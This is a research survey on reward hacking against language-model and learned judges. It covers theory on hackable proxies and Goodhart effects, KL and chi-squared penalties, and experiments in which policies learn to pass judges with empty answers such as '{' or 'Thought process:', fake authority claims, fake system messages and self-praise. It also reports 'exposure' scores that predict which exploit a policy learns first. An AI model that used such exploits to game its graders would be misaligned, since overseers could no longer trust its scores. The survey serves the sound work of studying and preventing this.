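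This works only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean the attic with a probability of 50%. The proxy then ranks a 50% chance of a clean attic, worth 0.5, above a kitchen that is certain to be clean, but the true reward ranks the kitchen higher. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same reward.

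The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the weight vectors of two such sums point in different directions, and the agent can adjust its behaviour freely, some small adjustment will raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

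The main theorem doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues showed that useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this finite result, adding a condition that excludes the degenerate case where all the policies' action frequencies lie on one line. The paper also derives the main theorem from a more general theory that covers errors in an agent's model of its environment.

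A judge with purely random errors passes the test, because its average reward rises with the true success rate whenever *J* is positive. But if the errors depend on anything about an attempt other than whether it succeeded, the judge will almost certainly rank some pair of policies wrongly. No realistic accuracy score could show that a language-model judge is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. Their definition ignores how much true reward is at stake and whether training would ever lead from one policy to the other. It also counts harmless disagreements, where some elaborate behaviour would earn low proxy reward and high true reward. Their example is an agent rewarded for washing dishes that could have solved climate change instead. The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current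 situation and action. A judge that scores a whole video fits these assumptions only if the situation includes everything in the video so far.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Training on a proxy often helps at first, even if almost every proxy is hackable. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of the law.

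A policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy reward and the true reward each rise steadily across it in their own fixed direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward at first. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and moving in the new direction may reduce the true reward.

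For example, suppose a robot divides its time equally between idling, working and posing as if it had finished. The judge gives a reward of 0 for idling, 0.8 for working and 1 for posing, but only working has true value. The change in behavior that raises the judge's reward fastest and the change that raises true value fastest point in directions about 71 degrees apart.

| Stage | Idling | Working | Posing | Judge's reward | True reward |
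|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Idling reaches zero | 0% | 44% | 56% | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The fastest way to raise the judge's reward is to cut idling and give two thirds of the freed time to posing and one third to working. The true reward also rises while the robot does this. Once no idling is left, the robot can raise the judge's reward only by replacing work with posing. After this switch, the same amount of change in behaviour raises the judge's reward by less. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this slowdown is general, and use it to explain why a fall in true reward becomes more likely late in training.

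Fully maximizing an imperfect proxy need not lower the true reward. The researchers ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones, with proxies that blended the true reward with another randomly chosen reward. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of them. That percentage can't be used to estimate how often language-model judges cause problems, because it depends on how the researchers drew the random rewards. A judge's errors instead cluster around situations an agent can arrange, such as hidden objects and near misses.

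Karwowski and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour is too small to guarantee that the true reward is still rising. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. With a language-model judge, the designer would have to estimate the angle by checking a sample of behaviour against the ground truth, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The method also needs the action frequencies, which are hard to estimate for a robot or a long game.

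### Extreme errors and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true value of an attempt plus an error, and ask when a KL penalty keeps the error under control. Their answer depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, so extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

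When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and achieving no more true value. Suppose the chance that an attempt scores above *x* under the starting policy is 1/*x*³. Raising the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of roughly 0.15 from the starting policy. Raising the chance of scoring above a million from one in 10^18 to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. More than 99.99% of the new policy's attempts are then just like those of the starting policy, so the true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

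It can't happen in this form with a judge that answers yes or no, or gives a score from 1 to 5, because a bounded reward has no extreme values. A reward model trained on comparisons, like the one in *Motif*, has no built-in limit on its scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two such models for language and found that their rewards looked light-tailed, although they couldn't search every possible text. Agents can still exploit bounded scores in the ordinary way, as in the earlier example with β, where every score was between 0 and 1.

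The same paper contains the most encouraging of these formal results. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. For example, if both are normally distributed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. Even if the error has four times the variance of the true value, a fifth of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value.

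Everything here depends on independence, and it isn't enough for the judge to be right on average. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge makes no errors on very good or very bad attempts. On those between −1 and 1, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. An attempt can then get an extremely high score by being extremely good or by being mediocre and very lucky, and luck is far more common. However high the required score, nearly all the attempts that reach it have a true value of at most 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It works out at 1, the top of the mediocre range, but either way the true value stops growing.)

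They acknowledge that real judges seem to violate independence, and suggest that this is why true quality still eventually falls in experiments with light-tailed reward models. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to satisfy a judge. The judge favoured certain keywords when grading explanations, and the system ended up wrapping every explanation in them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no better at finding defects. The system didn't use reinforcement learning, but it kept whatever scored well, which made the judge's consistent preference for keywords easy to find.

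### Staying near behaviour the judge gets right

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. Their definition therefore requires the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward across the situations a chosen starting policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

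In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars influence traffic, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But cars trained on speed alone block the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal the problem.

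Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. If *r* is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations of reward under the starting policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the policy has moved. It averages the ratio of new to starting probabilities and subtracts 1, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. A behaviour that becomes 1,900 times more common counts as about 1,900 in the χ² average and 7.6 in the KL average, so χ² penalizes a rare exploit much more heavily when it becomes dominant.

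In the earlier example, the judge's reward has a correlation of 0.998 with true success under the starting policy. At a β of 0.1, the formula guarantees that true success rises by at least 47 percentage points, and it rises by 49. At a β of 0.02, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. True success falls by 46 points despite the nearly perfect correlation.

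To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with and without a χ² penalty. Four of the proxy rewards were hand-written. In the text task, a small reward model gave the proxy reward and a larger one gave the true reward. The figures are median true rewards over five runs.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
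| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Writing text | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

Every agent trained without the penalty did worse than the policy it was supposed to improve on, and every agent trained with it did better. So optimizing a hackable proxy can improve the true reward, at least when the agent stays close enough to familiar behaviour. But Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty strength for each task, and identifying it requires the true reward, which a designer relying on a judge may not have.

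The penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. Language-model training usually penalizes changes in the choice of output. In a long task, slight changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. For example, giving a patient slightly too little insulin at each step can push their glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in both the situations the agent reaches and its actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a single written answer, but not for a robot or a game agent.

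The definition can miss an exploit. The drawer-opening arm trained on Robometer learned to open the wrong drawer, but it also opened the right one more often than before, so the definition doesn't count this as reward hacking. The theory also applies only if the judge can rank the starting policy's behaviour. On the demonstration clips for nut assembly, the original judge accepted unfinished work more often than finished work, so it wouldn't have counted as a correlated proxy there. If a robot starts with random movements and never succeeds, its true success doesn't vary, so the judge's scores can't correlate with it. Keeping the robot close to those movements would also stop it from learning the task.

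## Controlled experiments: which flaws of a judge get exploited first

A judge usually has many flaws, and the theory doesn't predict which ones an agent will exploit. Finding out requires dozens of training runs that differ in one respect, and a reliable record of which rewarded attempts actually succeeded. Such runs are expensive with robots, so much of the evidence comes from language models that answer mathematics problems. A program can check whole-number answers exactly, and a small training run takes a few hours on one graphics processor.

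The judge in these experiments sees the policy's answer, the correct answer and sometimes the question, and decides whether the two answers match. A program could do this for whole numbers, but researchers use a language model as the judge so that they can keep the program's verdicts as a hidden ground truth.

Some of the results may not carry over to agents that act in an environment. A policy can write a bad answer in one go, but the NetHack agent had to kill a mold, eat it and wait beside another monster before it earned anything. Researchers can also measure how often a bad answer passes by pasting it into a judge's prompt hundreds of times, but to test a gripper that hides an object, they would have to stage the scene each time. And a robot can change what its judge sees by moving things, whereas a policy that writes answers can only change the answer.

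### Judges that accept a colon

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a failed training run. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the judge. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its answers consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of all its answers as correct.

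They then tested the judges without training anything. They submitted ten answers with no content, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:", to five sets of questions and counted how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | False positives, average | False positives, worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
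| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst when the answer to a high-school mathematics problem was a blank space. On a standard test of judging ordinary answers, it was right 95% of the time and Qwen2.5 94.3%. Such tests use answers from models that are trying to solve the problem, so they give little evidence of how well a judge handles answers from a policy that has stopped trying.

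In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave a small judge the answer "{" to a problem whose correct answer is 0.3. The judge's output described "{" as a set containing only the number 0.3 and treated that set as equivalent to the number. It had apparently taken the 0.3 from the correct answer in its own prompt. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges may go wrong differently, by solving the problem themselves and comparing their own solution with the correct answer, ignoring what the policy wrote. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5's average false-positive rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero when Zhao's team removed the question from the prompt.

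### Why a probe doesn't predict the exploit

Like the rankings of game messages, a test of this kind, called a static probe, shows only which flaws a policy could exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found a case where the results of the probes and the training runs differed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with one of two small judges. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model. The second was a version of it that they had trained to check answers, and it judged ordinary answers more accurately. In both cases a program checked each answer first, and the judge received only the answers that the program rejected.

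With the specially trained judge, the reward rose sharply after about 450 rounds of training. The researchers used GPT-4o as an independent check, and its scores showed no matching improvement and had fallen steeply by the end. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. The policy trained with the general model didn't do this, even though that judge had also failed the probes. The general model accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, compared with 29.5% for the specially trained judge, and 20.8% of gibberish answers, compared with 10.6%.

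The researchers suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the general model's flaws. But both runs started from the same policy, so a difference between the judges, or chance, must have made one judge's flaws easier to find.

A probe also covers only the answers that somebody thought to try. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a search that builds bad answers from words to which the judge assigns a high probability of coming next. Groups of answers found this way had false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. Earlier automated attacks found strings so improbable that no policy would write them. The newer answers read more like text a model might write, though the search uses the judge's probabilities, and the policy's may be quite different.

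### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a simple score that includes the policy's habits. Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that follow the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern.

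In these experiments the policy wrote 256 answers per step, eight for each of 32 problems. One starting policy claimed authority in 2.13% of its answers, or about 5.5 per step, with sentences such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The judge accepted 61% of them, so the exposure was 3.3 rewarded answers per step. The same policy claimed in 0.59% of its answers, or 1.5 per step, that unnamed theorems proved it right. The judge accepted 90% of these, for an exposure of 1.4. A probe would have flagged the theorems as the worse flaw because the judge accepted them at a higher rate, but the policy exploited the claim of authority first.

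Researchers measure exposure before training starts, using a few thousand samples from the starting policy and a few hundred queries to the judge for each pattern.

### Planting the patterns

The small policy in these experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, almost never wrote such answers by itself. Lyu and colleagues found 19 among 174,760 answers. At that rate, even a judge that accepted them all would reward about one such answer every 36 training steps.

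They therefore planted the patterns, using 14 kinds of bad answer, 13 from the earlier probes by Huang, Zeng and colleagues and one from those by Zhao and colleagues. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct solutions, replaced some with bad answers, and briefly trained the policy to imitate the mixture. They made three starting policies this way. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, with a different percentage for each policy.

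If a judge and a policy both favour a certain format, nobody can tell which preference led to the exploit. The rotation separated the two, because the judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same across the three starting policies while the pattern's frequency changed about tenfold.

The experiment consisted of 36 main runs of 300 steps each. The four core judges included the two that Huang, Zeng and colleagues had compared, and xVerify, which accepted almost none of the bad answers. Each core judge was used to train all three starting policies on hard problems and on easy ones, for 24 runs. Three more judges were used to train the same policies on hard problems only, for nine runs. The other three runs were controls, which used policies without planted patterns.

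Every ten steps, the researchers gave the policy 100 separate problems, twice each. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. The hidden program that decided which answers were wrong agreed with a person on 195 of 200 answers. In the other five, the policy had the right answer but hadn't put it in the required box.

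### Which pattern came first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure.

| Score measured before training | Top-ranked pattern came first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

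The AUROC, calculated on the 24 core runs, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. Exposure beats the false-positive rate by only 0.037. Much of the ranking is easy because the judges rarely or never accept many of the patterns, and any score that uses the false-positive rate puts those at the bottom. The difference shows when the judges are fairly likely to accept several patterns and the task is to predict which one is exploited first.

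When scoring risk by accuracy, Lyu and colleagues gave less accurate judges higher scores, so a value below 0.5 means that exploitation was somewhat more common with the more accurate judges. With only four judges, this is weak evidence of a general rule, but it doesn't support choosing a judge by its accuracy.

The experiment also partly explains why, on hard problems, the specially trained small judge led to exploitation with all three starting policies and the small general model with only one. Both judges trained the same starting policies, so frequency can't explain the difference. But the specially trained judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the general model on 13%. The original probe hid most of this gap because it averaged "{" with other symbols.

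The result of twelve out of twelve is less conclusive than it sounds, because the 12 runs share three starting policies. Planted answers also made up a large share, about a quarter, of the examples those policies had imitated. To address both problems, the researchers built six new starting policies with only two patterns each, planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure disagreed with one of its two ingredients, and recorded their predictions before training. They ran each pair twice, and the table gives the starting figures for one of the two runs.

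| Pair | Pattern | Frequency | Accepted | Exposure | First? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | Unnamed theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | |
| 3 | Unnamed theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 3 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | |

The pattern that the judge accepted less often came first in the first two pairs, and the pattern that the policy wrote less often came first in the third. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure came first, but its exposure was always more than twice its rival's, so these runs don't test cases where the two exposures are close.

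Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would start. In the main runs, it began at about step 280 divided by the exposure, as would happen if a pattern had to be rewarded a roughly fixed number of times before it spread. For the claim of authority in the first pair, this formula predicts step 82 (90% range 44 to 153), and exploitation began at step 60. In all six of these runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central prediction, and the ranges are wide.

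### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It did not occur in any run on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times in eight, although some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4.

The reason lies largely in how GRPO compares the eight answers to a problem. It subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of

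√(7(1 − q) / (8q)),

and a rejected one has a negative advantage, −√(7q / (8(1 − q))).

| Accepted out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

On a hard problem, an exploit that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group, which gives it an advantage of about 2.5. On an easy problem, where the judge also accepts perhaps five honest answers, the exploit's advantage is only about 0.5.

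The second column of advantages matters just as much. In groups where one answer in eight passes, an exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an average advantage of about 0.61 × 2.47 − 0.39 × 0.35, or 1.4, so training makes it more common. In groups where six in eight pass, its average advantage is about −0.3, so training makes it rarer. Training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers to the same problem. In the first ten steps, the judges that the policies could fool accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an exploit with a 61% chance of passing was well above average on the hard problems but no better than honest work on the easy ones.

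To account for this, Lyu and colleagues tried a second score, the false-positive rate minus the average acceptance rate. Its AUROC was 0.993, mainly because it ranks the harmless patterns on easy problems lower. They warn that the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty wasn't the only difference. The gap in acceptance rates remained among problems from a single source, but they didn't train policies on those problems alone.

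This is a problem for designers, because they use reinforcement learning to teach an agent things it can't yet do reliably. An untrained robot arm is even less reliable at its task than the policy is on hard problems. Dividing by the standard deviation is particular to GRPO, but subtracting an average is common in reinforcement learning. The researchers calculate that without the division, an accepted exploit would still count for about twice as much on hard problems.

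### The first exploit doesn't always last

Exposure is measured on the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but little about later ones. In six runs, a second pattern took off after the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often than the first. In one of these runs, "{" took off at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{", even though its exposure at the start was lower than that of any pattern that took off first in a run.

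The advantage also explains this. Early in training, most answers fail, so an exploit can become more common with almost any acceptance rate above about 20%. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, the group's average reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then become more common only if the judge accepts it even more often and the policy still writes it occasionally. In one run with the claim of authority and the unnamed theorems, the policy stopped writing about theorems before that pattern could become more common, and the claim of authority remained the main exploit.

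These runs had no KL penalty, so the policy with the highest possible reward would write whatever the judge accepts most often. Exposure indicates which exploit the policy learns first as it trains toward that optimum.

### Blocking one pattern

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the runs with one pattern blocked by a program, which rejected it whatever the judge decided. They recorded their predictions before training and chose cases where exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different results.

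In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. A designer would probably fix that flaw first after a probe, but blocking it did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. In the other two runs they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. Use of a different pattern rose sharply instead, 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

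Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure failed, the fake system message had the highest exposure. The judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers overall, so using it earned the policy little extra reward.

### When the exploit goes along with honest work

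A lone "{" replaces an attempt to solve the problem, but in open-ended writing an exploit can be part of an otherwise good answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a flaw in the judge rather than a habit in the policy. Their judge scored answers against a list of requirements and added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two sets of tasks, one about health, with four biases for each set.

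The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two it wrote the feature too rarely to discover the bonus, which would fit the idea that exposure matters. During the first 60 steps, the odds that an answer contained the feature were about half as high for good answers as for bad ones in the two settings where exploitation started last, and roughly equal in the three where it started earliest.

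The proposed explanation is that when a feature tends to appear in good answers, training the policy to do the task also makes that feature more common. The feature can then spread before the bonus has had much effect, and a measurement on the starting policy would miss this growth. Six runs are too few to establish this explanation, and the quality of the answers was itself scored by a language model.

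### How far the prediction reaches

The biggest limitation of the main experiment is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns. None of the three control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps, although they used the most vulnerable judge. The experiment shows which flaw a policy exploits once it regularly writes several kinds of bad answer, but not how it comes to write them. Exploitation increased with the dose, as expected, from none of 112 cases at the lowest dose to two at the middle one and seven at the highest, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

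Policies can also discover exploits that nobody planted. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained discovered "Thought Process:" this way, despite a weak KL penalty. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a policy that discovered "{". It wrote 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as in the controlled runs, so it would have produced nearly one bad answer per step even if it had started out writing them as rarely as the small policy did. The small policy had 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might also find exploits outside the 14 patterns.

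All the controlled runs also used the same training settings. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can begin exploiting a reward at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. The formula for the starting step therefore probably applies only to similar settings. The order in which patterns take off may depend less on these settings, but the experiments don't test that.

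Newer judges no longer have some of these flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost nothing else on the list. The other rejected nearly everything on the list but accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems.

Exposure is also harder to measure in larger training runs. The researchers sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each set of problems. If a pattern never appears among them, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%, which at 256 answers per step means at most one rewarded answer every five steps. At 8,192 answers per step, the same pattern could still earn six rewards per step, more than most of the patterns that took off first in the two-pattern runs earned.

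## How exploitation grows with optimization pressure

People use "optimization pressure" to mean at least three things: training a policy for longer, starting with a more capable policy, and using a judge that is weaker relative to the policy. There is good evidence that longer training against a flawed reward makes exploitation worse. The evidence on policy capability is mixed, and researchers disagree about whether a judge's absolute strength matters or only its strength relative to the policy.

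### Training for longer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how longer training affected policies that answered a wide range of written requests. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its preferences. They trained each policy on a smaller model's scores and tracked the large model's scores for the policy's answers.

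The true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward closely followed

true reward = d × (α − β log d).

The starting policy has a true reward of 0, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how quickly the policy improves at first, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The true reward peaks when log *d* equals α/β − 1. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

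| KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 (peak) | 1.79 |
| 50 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.84 |

By a KL divergence of 4, this policy has already achieved four fifths of its maximum gain. The curve is then so flat that somebody checking quality occasionally, with a noisy measure, could easily miss the peak. On any curve of this form, the policy has lost its whole gain once the KL divergence reaches *e*² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. So if a policy peaks after 1,000 steps, it will return to its starting quality after about 2,700.

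A larger proxy had almost the same α but a smaller β. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small improvements in the proxy have a large effect. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, and its height rises from 1.8 to 3.1.

Gao and colleagues chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several on their data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. They have better evidence for a similar formula, d × (α − βd), which describes best-of-*n* sampling, where the designer takes *n* answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods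 that train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

KL divergence is useful for tracking progress within one training method, but not for comparing methods. Taking the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of only about 6, while reinforcement learning needs far more for the same improvement. In these experiments, a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

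### A judge without the right answer

In the controlled experiments on mathematics, the judges could see the correct answer, but designers mostly need a language-model judge when no correct answer is available. Zhou (2026) studied this harder case in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using grade-school mathematics problems and keeping the correct answers hidden from the judge as ground truth.

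Zhou trained Qwen3 models by self-play. For each question, the model wrote four answers and judged for itself which were correct. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a reward model. Zhou also told the model to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers to exploit.

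After two rounds, the share of its own answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its true accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. Over five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflated acceptance rate came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

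The judge could have become more lenient because it was the same model as the policy. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the later answers, so the policy had learned to write wrong answers that were more convincing in general. The later answers were shorter and well laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

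The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a ceiling. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects, then

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m.

Since *f* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. The table shows how close it came.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, short answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 |
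| 8B model, short answers | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 |
| 4B model, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 |

Training pushed the gap almost up to its ceiling when the policy was usually wrong. The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it would hold for any judge. But a large part of the gap existed before training. The 4B model's gap started at 51 points, and self-play added about 23.

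Letting the judge choose from more programs has a similar effect without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and used the judge to pick one. With only one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate on hidden tests. With 16, the gap was 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

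### Judges that use a rubric

A good answer in medicine or science has to do several things at once, so designers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the judge marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as a substitute for ground truth. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% in each field.

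Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. They called this share the exploitation rate.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures don't measure the share of all rewards that were false. An inconsistent judge will credit some criteria for the first time by mistake even if the policy hasn't changed, so the starting levels include ordinary error. The rate can also rise because the policy is running out of real improvements to make. Either way, a growing share of what the policy learned under the weak judge was worthless.

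HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, showed the same split. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end, or very nearly, so it did not indicate that the policy had peaked.

The kinds of error hardly changed during training. Most often, the judge gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, one exploit sometimes replaced another. Perhaps partial answers to a rubric are too varied for a single exploit to dominate, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

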